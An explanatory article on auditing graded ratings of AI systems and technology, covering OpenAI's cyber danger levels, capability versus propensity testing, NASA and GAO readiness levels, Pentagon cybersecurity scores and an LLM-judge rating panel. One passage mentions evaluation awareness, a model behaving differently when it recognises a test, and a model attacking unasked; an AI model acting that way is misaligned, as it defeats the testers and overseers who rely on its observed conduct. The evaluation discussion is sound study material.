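# Auditing AI capability and propensity ratings against graded frameworks

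## What a graded rating of an AI system claims

A graded rating places an AI system on one step of an ordered scale. Some scales measure how ready a system is for use, a practice that began with NASA's technology readiness levels. Others measure how dangerous a system's abilities are, and a few measure how it tends to behave when its instructions leave room for choice. People use these ratings to make decisions, such as whether a ministry buys a system or a company holds a model back. Often the company that built the system also assigned the rating. An outsider auditing a rating first has to work out exactly what it means.

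### One rating, taken apart

One example of a graded rating is the claim that a model is below the critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made this claim about its model GPT-5.6 Sol in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which rates the model High, one level below Critical.

A rating of "this model" also depends on what surrounds the model. A model can't carry out an attack without a harness, the software that gives it tasks, tools and memory and, in a test, records its answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later placed the company's next model, Astra, at Critical "with the right tools and access". The same model with fewer tools might deserve a lower rating. The company around the product matters too, because a model that is never released to customers can still do harm inside the laboratory or be stolen. *Frontier AI Auditing*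 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticizes policies that rate models one at a time, because several models may together exceed a danger level that each stays under alone.

A level is a step on an ordered scale, defined by a condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyberattack. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can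 plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may change.

A rating depends on how many systems the rater counts as "many" and where the rater draws the line between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened", so two honest raters could assign different levels based on the same test results. Kasirzadeh treats this as a problem of reliability, meaning consistency between raters, and distinguishes it from validity, meaning whether the level tracks the underlying risk. Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the level serves as a proxy, and raters can agree perfectly on a level that tracks the wrong thing.

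High and Critical are also thresholds that oblige the developer to act when a model crosses them. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers* that such tiers are useful mainly because the company commits to a response for each tier before it knows which one its next model will reach. They add that where to set the tiers is a political choice, which governments were leaving to the companies at the time.

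The evidence for the rating comes mostly from tests, and a test shows only the ability that testers manage to elicit, or draw out, through prompts, tools, training and multiple attempts. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed with better support, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes this gap as its starting point. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which senior management accepts or rejects, so the rating is a self-assessment. It may still be right, and company staff usually know the system better than outsiders do.

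### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capability is what it can do when it has proper prompts and equipment and tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when several courses of action are open to it. For example, a driving examiner who watches a learner reverse into a tight space knows that the learner can park. But one drive with an examiner in the passenger seat is poor evidence of the learner's habits, such as whether they will keep to the speed limit on an empty road two years later.

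One success is nearly enough to show that an AI system has a capability. The exceptions arise because a system can guess a multiple-choice answer or may have seen the test questions in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such exposure in training as a cause of inflated scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also cites a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". But luck is an unlikely explanation for a break-in to a well-defended network that takes dozens of correct steps, so one documented success at that task establishes that the system can do it.

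A failure to elicit a capability is much weaker evidence than a success, because the tester may have asked badly, stopped too early or withheld a tool. This is a problem for a rating of "below Critical", which claims that an ability is absent. Even a thousand failed attempts would not prove that claim, and one attack of the right kind would refute it. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet it also allows the internal group to conclude that a model lacks High or Critical capability when its scores on automated tests stay below thresholds the company set beforehand. This may be the only workable routine for a company that releases models often, but the inference from "we did not get the model to do it" to "the model cannot do it" is only as strong as the effort to elicit the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research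 Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

A propensity is a rate over many situations, so the arithmetic is different. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in one situation out of a thousand. A test of 100 situations will miss this behaviour about nine times in ten, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90. A tester who wants at most a 5 percent chance of missing it needs about 3,000 situations, and these have to resemble the ones the model will meet in use. A single bad instance proves that the rate is above zero, which is already too high for some kinds of conduct, but it does not show how far above zero the rate is. A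 model may also recognise that it is in a test and act differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and testing more situations does not fix this.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that more of a capability always helps with a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, a driver at a junction needs enough caution to avoid a crash, but not so much that they never pull out. The best value on a scale for a tendency may therefore be somewhere in the middle.

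Estimates of danger usually need to cover both capability and propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that knowing a system can complete a task does little to predict when it will attempt it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by the Georgetown research centre CSET, has developers consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as capabilities. OpenAI's cyber levels cover only capability, which is reasonable when the worry is misuse, because a criminal directing the model supplies the intention. When the worry is that a model will attack somebody unasked, a "below Critical" rating leaves out how likely the model is to try.

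### Ordered steps and the weakest part

The numbers on most graded scales show only the order of the levels. Going from level 3 to level 4 may take a month, and going from 4 to 5 may take ten years. Averages of these numbers can therefore be misleading. Suppose one system is at level 1 for its data and level 5 for its software, while another is at level 3 for both. Each averages 3. If the top level were renamed "10", the order of the levels would be the same and neither system would have changed, but the first would average 5.5 and the second would still average 3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also objects to combining different kinds of safety evidence into a single score because readers can no longer see why a system received it.

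The lowest level survives any such renaming. For the first system it is the bottom step under either set of labels, and for the second it is the third step. Many readiness scales use it for this kind of case, under what one may call the weakest-part rule: a system whose essential parts stand at levels L₁ to Lₙ receives the level

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, adopt the rule from earlier readiness frameworks that the least mature part limits the overall rating, and apply it to both a system's components and its foundations. A pipeline that joins a mature component to a new prototype counts as a prototype. A project with impressive experiments but no clear legal right to its data can be rated no higher than the legal gap allows.

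The weakest-part rule makes sense where every part has to work. It is too harsh if one part can stand in for another, as a spare pump can. On a danger scale, the highest-rated part sets the rating instead, because a single open route to harm is enough. OpenAI joins its two conditions for Critical with "or", so a model that meets either one is Critical, however weak it is on the other. The weakest-part rule is also sensitive to mistakes. If raters judge six parts and, independently, mark each one too low one time in ten, then 47 percent of systems will have at least one mark that is too low, which may lower the whole rating. For readiness, this error is at least on the cautious side.

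The consequences of a rating error depend on its direction. A readiness rating that is too high puts an unfinished system into service, and one that is too low leaves a useful system unused. For danger ratings, the more serious harm can come from a level that is too low, because the model is released without the safeguards it needs. A level that is too high wastes the developer's time and money and keeps a useful tool from its users. OpenAI aims for tests with high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (the share of real threshold crossings that set off an alarm). Earlier alarms generally raise recall and lower precision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra and tightened its controls before it had a firm answer, which favoured recall. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the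 condition.

### Inflated ratings

An inflated rating is more favourable to the rated party than the evidence supports, so it may be too high or too low, depending on what the scale rewards. A seller gains from a high readiness level, because buyers pay for finished technology. A developer who faces costly safeguards, or a halt to its work, gains from a low danger level. One company can have both incentives for the same skill, if it wants its model's ability to find software flaws to look large in a table of benchmark results and small in a danger assessment. The incentive to report a low danger level is not always the stronger one, since a frightening level also advertises a powerful product. An auditor does better to ask what the rated party stands to gain in each case than to assume that self-assessments always err upwards.

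This can happen without anyone lying. The developer usually picks the tests, and a test that suits the system is easy to defend on technical grounds. Optimism also contributes. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink in close-knit teams, whose members keep their doubts to themselves, and pressure on safety staff to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Missing information can also skew a rating. Vasquez and colleagues, whose scale is applied to written descriptions, treat a missing statement about, say, data quality as neutral and lower the level only for an admitted gap. They do this because a short description will always omit something, but it means a candid description can score below an evasive one of the same project. Danger scales have a similar problem, because an attack that nobody tried leaves the same blank in the record as one the model could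 not carry out.

Outside critics can also misread a lack of test results. Gaps in testing create uncertainty, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that they do not prove a dangerous ability exists. An ability that nobody has tested should be rated "unknown", though many scales do not include that rating.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Checking a rating can mean several things. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. For the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator would set the model cyber tasks and report how it did, and could do so thoroughly without verifying OpenAI's own statement. A verifier would establish whether the tests took place as OpenAI described them, with the stated tools and results, and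 whether those results support the level.

An audit of frontier AI independently verifies a developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against a stated standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the word for reviews that an organisation carries out on itself, but here it means third-party work, by people who neither built the system nor depend on the outcome. In first-party work, the developer has access to the system but also a conflict of interest. A third party may be free of that conflict but still see too little, for example when it can only send questions to the finished product and read the replies.

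Published numbers do not close that gap by themselves. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on AI capability based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and released its own models' values. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, the values come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

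For this reason, a careful rating also includes an evidence level, which records the basis for the rating, from a written description at the lowest level to independent testing at the highest. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues do this for audits. Two models may both be rated "below Critical", one on its developer's word and the other after outsiders with full access spent months trying to use it to break into hardened systems. A buyer or regulator would be foolish to treat the two models alike.

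## Two US government scales and what outside checks found

Two scales that the US government uses when it buys weapons have a much longer record of outside checks than the danger levels that AI companies use. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) grade how close a technology is to working in real use. The other scale grades how well a defence contractor protects sensitive data on its computers. On both scales, the people who want the contract or funding often produce the first rating.

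### The nine readiness levels

The readiness scale began at NASA. Héder's *From NASA to EU* (2017) recounts that in 1969 the agency was planning space stations for the years after Apollo and needed to know whether the technology was far enough along to start. The proposed solution was a readiness review, similar to the checks a crew makes before a flight. A NASA researcher devised a seven-level scale in 1974, and formal definitions followed in 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

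By 1989 NASA wanted to develop some technology before any mission required it. This technology would not have been proven in flight, so the agency needed another way to show mission managers how ready it was. The 1989 scale required different levels for different kinds of parts. A mission could use electronic circuits at level 5, after tests in a simulated environment on the ground, but a propulsion system had to reach at least level 6, and preferably 7. John Mankins added levels 8 and 9 soon afterwards, and later wrote a paper with examples for every level.

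Each level names what has to work and under what conditions, and GAO's guide lists the evidence that an assessor should ask for. For hardware, in shortened form:

| Level | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Published research |
| 2 | Somebody has formulated a concept or application | Papers that outline and analyse it |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment support the critical function | Laboratory measurements set against predictions |
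| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Results from a rough build, and how it differs from the planned system |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Tests of the build, joined to supporting parts, in simulated conditions of use |
| 6 | A model or prototype works in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Test results from real conditions, with the problems and planned fixes |
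| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Tests of the final version across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions | Operational test reports |

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999), a report on weapons programmes, illustrates the scale with an imaginary aircraft radio. The radio is at level 3 when analysis and a few tests, such as a test of a circuit, support the idea. At level 5, its basic elements work together, but as loose parts on a sheet of plywood. At level 6, a generic model works in the laboratory. For level 7, engineers put the parts into a realistic case and fly the radio on a stand-in for the intended aircraft. At level 8, the final radio works in the intended aircraft's cockpit alongside the other equipment. It reaches level 9 after several successful test missions.

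This makes the evidence part of the level. An expert may be confident that the radio would work in an aircraft, but the radio can't reach level 7 until it has worked in one.

The phrase "relevant environment", which separates level 5 from level 4, is more open to dispute. Under GAO's guide, assessors define it by the conditions of real use that most threaten the technology, so a sensor for a desert vehicle might need tests in heat and dust but not in salt water. The guide also warns that organisations use such terms differently. For software, the Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) is more specific. Level 5 requires a detailed architecture that shows everything affecting the software, level 6 requires results on realistic problems at full scale, and level 7 requires acceptable performance under real loads, with users, security demands and limited bandwidth.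 Assessors still have to judge whether a test that doesn't quite match the definition is equivalent to one that does.

### What happened to products with immature technology

In 1999 the Pentagon planned to raise annual spending on new weapons to about $60 billion, 40 percent more than in 1997. At the request of a Senate subcommittee, GAO examined 23 technologies that developers had put, or tried to put, into new products. Nineteen came from five weapons programmes. The four commercial ones were three car features from Ford and a solar cell array from the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what level it was at when it entered the product, and compared their answers with what happened next.

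The starting levels ran from 2 to 9. Programmes whose key technologies stood at levels 6 to 8 at launch met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to do so. Defence programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below saw significant overruns. GAO published figures for four products:

| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
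| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | none | none |

The submunition was a guided weapon that found tanks by their sound. Its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies when the Army launched the programme, and the Army did not build a prototype until more than six years later. The Navy, by contrast, tested a new periscope for its Virginia-class submarine at sea on another submarine in 1992 and 1993, before making it a requirement in 1995. The Virginia-class programme was still within 15 percent of its cost and schedule estimates when GAO reported, but it was too early in development for GAO to include it in the table.

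Four products are a small sample, and GAO did not choose them at random. It picked commercial firms known for developing advanced products quickly, so their good results are no surprise. The managers also rated their technologies after they knew how the projects had gone. A manager whose helicopter is years late may remember its electronics as immature because that is less embarrassing than bad management. The definitions limit this bias somewhat because they depend on whether events such as a sea trial took place. GAO also says that Comanche's troubles had many causes, including changes to its funding and scope.

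Comparing parts within the Comanche programme avoids some of these problems, because the parts shared the same funding cuts and changes of plan. The engine and rotor entered at level 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The integrated avionics and the infrared night-vision system entered at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5. Both contributed to the extra cost and delay. The comparison covers only a handful of parts in one helicopter, but it supports GAO's view that the starting level matters.

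GAO also looked at why the Pentagon kept accepting immature technology. The department's research organisations usually had money to take a technology only as far as level 5, while weapons programmes had much larger budgets. Moving a technology into a programme early was often the only way to fund the rest of its development. New programmes also competed for funds by promising unique performance, and a manager who asked for an extra year to solve a technical problem could lose the money for the next phase. At Ford, by contrast, product managers could refuse a technology. The Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much, and readiness levels don't measure cost.

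GAO recommended that key technologies reach about level 7 before the Pentagon commits to developing and producing a weapon, but reported that a lower level could be acceptable when a programme had plenty of time and money. The Pentagon generally agreed, and formally endorsed the scale in 2001.

### How an assessment should work

GAO's 2020 guide sets out five steps for assessing readiness, based on work with more than 180 experts.

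The first step is to write a plan and choose a team. The programme manager drafts the plan, which states the purpose of the assessment, the definitions, the evidence that will count and how the team will handle disagreement. The team then reviews the plan and can ask for changes. GAO recommends three to five experts with experience in judging maturity, and for a major decision they should come from outside the programme. Their credentials and signed statements of independence go on file. If a field has too few experts for this, a separate review board can check the team's work.

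In the second step, the manager and the team decide which technologies are critical and need to be rated. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is new or used in a new way. The manager draws up a first list by breaking the whole system into its parts. The team confirms or changes the list and records why it left other technologies out.

This step can distort the result even if every individual rating is correct. In 2015 the Navy assessed the technology for its Columbia-class submarines, a programme of 12 vessels expected to cost $126 billion. GAO checked that assessment against its own criteria and reported in 2017 that the Navy had failed to list several technologies as critical and so had understated the technical risk. Under the weakest-part rule, removing a part from the list can raise the overall level but never lower it. A system with parts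 at levels 7, 7 and 4 is at level 4, but it moves to level 7 if the third part is judged not to be critical. Such omissions need not be deliberate. GAO found in 2002 that the Army had missed critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system partly because it had worked with similar technology for so long.

In the third step, the team rates each critical technology. It interviews the people who ran the tests and checks that the test item and conditions were close enough to the real ones, then assigns a level. If the team groups several technologies, the group takes the lowest level among them, and GAO rules out using an average. The team may also decline to assign a level when the tests are inconclusive, which amounts to the "unknown" rating that many scales lack. Some agencies use calculators that turn answers to standard questions into a level. Supporters value the consistency of these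 calculators, while critics worry that assessors will tick boxes without thinking.

In the fourth step, the head of the team writes a report with precise references to the evidence. Management checks it for factual errors and responds in writing. A manager who disagrees with a level must support the objection with evidence. The objection goes into the report alongside the team's finding, so the manager cannot quietly replace the team's level with a better one.

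The last step is to use the report. When a technology falls short, the programme can plan the work needed to bring it up to standard, look for an alternative, or revise its cost and schedule estimates. The report should arrive well before the decision that depends on it. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

GAO considers optimism pervasive in weapons buying. Managers may assume that experience with earlier programmes will carry over, or accept an immature technology because its promised performance attracts funding. Contractors have a particular reason to be optimistic before they win a contract. On one weather satellite programme, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature at the start, and another turned out to be less mature than believed when the contractor tested it further.

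GAO's guide still recommends self-assessment for engineers who want to track their own progress between major decisions. An outside team can also build on self-assessments. When the Navy was choosing a design for a radar-jamming pod in 2019, an independent Navy team reviewed two competing contractors' self-assessments, along with further information and working demonstrations, before the programme settled on its buying strategy.

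The Pentagon's 2023 guidebook adopts GAO's five steps but gives the programme manager more control. The manager proposes the list of critical technologies, assigns the experts after consulting the Under Secretary for research and engineering, supplies them with evidence and prepares the report of their findings. In GAO's version, the head of the expert team writes the report. The guidebook is advisory, but federal law separately requires an independent review for the largest programmes. Before such a programme enters full development, an official must either certify that its technology has worked in a relevant environment or issue a waiver.

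As a safeguard, the Department of Defense has the Under Secretary's office comment on the plan, suggest additions to the list of technologies and give the deciding official its own assessment. That office does not run the programme, so it has less reason to want a high level. However, the office draws on the manager's report for its assessment and may not notice a test that the report leaves out.

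### What the scale lost on the way to Europe

The scale spread to the European Space Agency in the mid-2000s and then to fields that had little to do with space. In 2011 an expert group on industrial technologies advised the European Union to use the scale throughout its research funding. From 2014 the EU used the levels to define which projects it wanted in parts of Horizon 2020, its main research programme. In the nanotechnology section, for example, it asked for projects that started at level 4 or 5 and aimed for level 6.

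Héder argues that the EU adopted the levels without most of what had made them useful. NASA and the Pentagon developed guidelines for assessing a technology and brought in assessors from outside the team building it. The EU published nine short definitions and, except for space technology, introduced them without a method of assessment. If an applicant rates a new material at level 5 and a reviewer rates it at level 4, they have no agreed criteria for settling the disagreement. The EU also left out NASA's separate standards for circuits and propulsion.

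At NASA, the cost multiplied at nearly every step from technology readiness level 3 to level 8. A Boeing chief scientist reported in 2008 that most of the company's projects reached level 6 before they had spent a tenth of their total funds. Yet one EU scheme for taking technologies from level 6 to level 9 planned grants of €1 million to €2 million, about as much as other projects in the same programme received for much earlier work.

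The expert group also wanted far more European research to reach the market, and Héder objects that it never asked how much failure is normal. He calculates that if a share d of projects fails at each of the eight steps from level 1 to level 9, a share of (1 − d)⁸ reaches level 9. That is about 66 percent of projects if 5 percent fail at each step, but only about 17 percent if 20 percent fail. NASA planned to end 15 to 20 percent of its early-stage projects every year.

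The scale also works poorly for software because it assumes that the operating environment stays the same. That is roughly true of space, but the conditions in which software has to work change. SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints of data, was safe from forgery in practice when it came out in 1995. By 2015 anyone could rent enough computing power to break it for around $100,000. The method hadn't changed, and the scale has no level for a technology that used to be ready. Héder concludes that a readiness level for information technology means little unless it comes with an environment and a date. The later versions of the scale for AI have the same problem.

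His evidence comes from policy documents, and hardly any of the EU projects that had to use the levels had finished when he wrote. His warning that applicants would abuse the levels was therefore a prediction. It is plausible, though applicants may not always overstate their level. A team applying for a grant open to technologies at level 5 gains by claiming level 5, whether its technology is really at 3 or at 7.

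### The score that contractors give themselves

The second scale measures cybersecurity. Since late 2020 the Pentagon has required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to file a score with the government, based on 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203.

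A half-finished measure usually counts as missing. One of the few exceptions is multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. A company loses five points if it has no multi-factor authentication, and three if only remote users and administrators are covered.

Unlike a rating under the weakest-part rule, the score is a sum, so it shows how much work remains better than it shows how easily someone could break in. A company that meets every requirement except multi-factor authentication still scores 105 out of 110, although an attacker with one stolen password might be able to get in.

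The Pentagon's scoring method also gives each score a separate confidence grade, based on the evidence behind it. Confidence is "low" when only the company has assessed itself, "medium" when government assessors review the company's documents, and "high" when they also examine the security measures and have the company demonstrate them.

The case of MORSECORP (MORSE), a Massachusetts defence contractor, shows how far a company's own score can be from an outsider's. According to the Justice Department's announcement of a settlement in March 2025, MORSE reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but an outside consultant told it in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. MORSE's reported score meant it had lost 6 of the 313 points that could be deducted, while the consultant's meant it had lost 252. MORSE did not correct the score on file until June 2023, three months after the government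 subpoenaed it. It agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had violated the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government.

One settlement isn't enough to estimate how many other contractors have inflated scores, especially since this case came from a whistleblower's lawsuit, and such lawsuits naturally involve the worst examples. The case does show that an outside check can find an inflated score and still fail to protect the buyer. The consultant reported the problem to MORSE but not to the Pentagon, which went on seeing a score of 104 for almost another year.

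### Certification by outsiders

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to unreliable self-assessment by contractors. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general had reported that contractors were not consistently putting in place the protections their contracts required. The department published the first version of CMMC in 2020, simplified it in 2021 and began adding it to contracts on 10 November 2025.

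The programme has three levels, and most of the argument concerns the second level, which covers the same 110 requirements as the score. In the first phase, contractors at this level could generally still assess themselves, with a senior official affirming the result. The second phase was due to begin on 10 November 2026 and would have required many of them to get a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years, but it was suspended in July 2026.

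The case for certification is that a company can claim a score of 104 without doing the work, which gives it an advantage over an honest competitor that paid for its security. A buyer who sees only the two scores can't tell which company did the work, but an outside assessor can, and companies that expect an assessment have a reason to score themselves accurately beforehand. Lawsuits are a weaker check because they depend on an insider coming forward, often years after the data was at risk.

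The main objection is the cost to small firms. In its 2024 rule the Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend nearly $105,000 over three years on certification at the second level, against about $37,000 for assessing itself. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures themselves, which the Pentagon said contractors were already required to have. A large manufacturer can spread the expense over many contracts, but a machine shop with one small Pentagon order may decide that the work isn't worth it. Certification also leaves some conflict of interest, because the contractor chooses and pays its assessor. But without the second phase, the Pentagon will depend mainly on scores that it rates as low-confidence under its own method.

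## Readiness levels written for AI systems

Several groups have rewritten the readiness levels for AI because success in one setting is weaker evidence of success in the next for a model than for hardware. A radio that has worked in one aircraft will probably work in another of the same type, but the accuracy of a model that recognises objects in photographs depends on how closely new photographs resemble the ones it learned from. Some groups now use language models to assign the levels. The rewritten scales differ most in how they treat evidence the rater never saw.

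### Where the hardware scale falls short

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) examine the problem for combat systems. They point out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while a model's failures depend on context. A target-recognition model may work well in clear weather and fail in fog, and one trained mostly on desert terrain may perform poorly in a jungle. Either could reach level 7 on the original scale after one good field demonstration in a desert on a clear day.

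GAO's guide has assessors test hardware under the conditions that most threaten it, but the developers of a neural network often can't identify those conditions in advance. They need many varied tests, including attempts to fool the model, before a readiness level is informative. A model can also stop being ready after launch, because retraining changes it and its accuracy may drift as real-world conditions diverge from its training data.

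Vasquez and colleagues summarise two adaptations that address different parts of the problem. In 2020 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, working for the European Commission, kept the nine levels and charted readiness against generality, the range of tasks or settings a technology is supposed to handle. Only narrow applications reached the top levels. A translation program for weather reports might be at level 9 while one for any conversation in any language is still in the laboratory, so a level for "machine translation" means little until the rater specifies the range.

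In 2022, Lavin and colleagues changed how machine learning projects move between readiness levels. Their scale runs from 0 to 9, and a project moves up only after passing a review by people from several disciplines. It can move back down if the model needs rework. To reach level 4, a team has to replace its tidy research data with noisy real-world data. The reviewers need a project's internal records, so an outsider who has only a published paper can't apply the scale.

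Browne and Bailey keep the idea of stages but add five criteria that a system has to meet:

- **Alignment:** the system pursues what its commanders intend, within their legal and ethical limits.
- **Justified confidence:** test results support trusting it.
- **Governance:** somebody oversees the system and can shut it off.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data represent the mission.
- **Human readiness:** the operators know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

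The readiness levels written for AI systems call for an independent team to do the assessment, because developers tend to be optimistic. But the levels don't set pass marks, so two assessors could agree that a model errs 5 percent of the time and still disagree about whether that is good enough for its job.

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, an earlier paper by Browne, Pike and Bailey, set out the same five criteria. According to Vasquez and colleagues, its case studies found that commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the original scale, could score as low as level 1 on the AI-specific one. Both ratings can be correct, because level 9 means that a system has worked in real use, which is possible without anyone having checked its training data or taught its users about its limits. A buyer can therefore infer little from a level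 9 rating, although the low AI-specific scores don't show that these systems were unsafe.

Even a sound model may stall if the institution receiving it isn't ready. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool for a public school system that estimates young children's body measurements from photographs. The team collected data at one school and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to other schools took over six more months because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site. A readiness level assigned to the software alone would not reflect this delay.

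### A scale for written descriptions

Investors and ministries often have to judge a project from a few pages of text. In August 2026 Vasquez and colleagues, who work at Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional, published the Unified AI Readiness Level for this purpose. It combines the two adaptations above with an older model that rates a project's data and other foundations. The main question at each level is where the developers produced their evidence:

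| Level | Evidence in the description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Principles only, no experiment |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or artificial data |
| 3 | Measured results on benchmarks or simulated data, compared with other methods |
| 4 | Components that work together in a controlled setting |
| 5 | Results on real data that represent the intended use |
| 6 | A demonstration inside a larger workflow, to people outside the research team |
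| 7 | A prototype in real use, such as a pilot or field trial |
| 8 | A complete system that has passed its tests and, in regulated fields, has official approval |
| 9 | Sustained operation, with monitoring and a process for retraining |

A benchmark result alone supports only level 3, however high the score. Developers who launch a product without monitoring it stay at level 8, so level 9 partly addresses Héder's complaint that readiness can expire.

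The rater then looks for admitted gaps in six areas: the definition of the task, access to data, the quality of the data, the legal right to use it, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. Each area receives a cap of 9, 6 or 4. A cap of 9 has no effect, and a cap of 4 marks the most serious gaps. There is one further cap, ρ, which is 7 if the system belongs to a regulated field and its developers don't state that it has approval, and 9 otherwise. With ℓ for the level that the evidence supports and c₁ to c₆ for the six caps, the result follows the weakest-part rule:

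L = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ).

Suppose a company has built an app that spots blight in photographs of potato leaves, and 40 farms are trying it out. A field pilot supports level 7. But the company admits in its description that it is unclear whether the farmers who supplied the training photographs agreed to commercial use. The legal cap is therefore 4. If the other areas show no gaps and the field isn't regulated, the level is

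L = min(7, 9, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 9) = 4.

If the farmers sign an agreement, the app returns to level 7 without any change to the software. Letting the agreement affect the level makes sense for a buyer, who could lose the product in a lawsuit. But level 4 then covers two different kinds of project, one that has never left the laboratory and another that works in the field but lacks a signed agreement. The buyer needs to see the separate caps as well as the final level.

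The rater gives no credit for plans and chooses the lower level when the evidence falls between two. The rater also judges a project by the breadth of its claims, an idea taken from Martínez-Plumed's charts. If the company advertised its app for "any crop" after testing it only on potatoes, the app would generally receive a lower level than if the company had advertised it only for potatoes.

### A panel of language models

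Vasquez and colleagues also built RAIL, a program that assigns these levels with a panel of language models. One judge reads the description and picks the level that the evidence supports. Six others each examine one of the areas that can cap the level. None of the seven sees another's answer, and a judge that imposes a cap has to quote the passage that justifies it. Ordinary code then takes the lowest of the first judge's level and any caps.

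An eighth model, the chief, reviews all of this and proposes a final level. The program takes the lower of the chief's level and the panel's, so the chief can lower the result but not raise it. In early trials, the designers had found that a single model doing the whole job would let an impressive experiment outweigh an admitted legal problem. A chief that could raise levels might repeat that mistake at the last step. The drawback is that the chief can't correct a cap that another judge imposed by mistake and can only record an objection.

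The researchers tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from their institute. A different language model first summarised the experiments in each thesis. Then Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated the theses in four ways:

| Scale | Rater | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original readiness levels | Single judge | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| Readiness levels adapted by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Single judge | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
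| Unified scale | Single judge | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Unified scale | RAIL panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

With the adapted scale, the single judge rated six of the ten theses at level 7, meaning a working prototype in real use. One of the six, from 2009, described an algorithm that reconstructed the shape of a single physical object using a real stereo camera. The judge gave this thesis a 7 despite noting that one object was weak evidence of wider use.

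Vasquez and colleagues present RAIL as a cure for this kind of inflation, but in their data most of the reduction comes from the scale. The most generous ratings are 1.7 levels above the panel's. Switching the single judge to the unified scale removes 1.5 levels of that gap, and replacing the single judge with the panel removes the remaining 0.2. The same judge was no more generous with the original hardware scale than with the unified one.

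The panel did find a problem that the single judge missed. A thesis on detecting tomatoes states that some classes were much more common than others in its real validation images. The single judge rated the thesis at 5 and reported no caps, but the panel's data-quality judge quoted that statement and capped the level at 4. Overall, the panel lowered two of the ten ratings, left the other eight unchanged, and took about six times the computing time.

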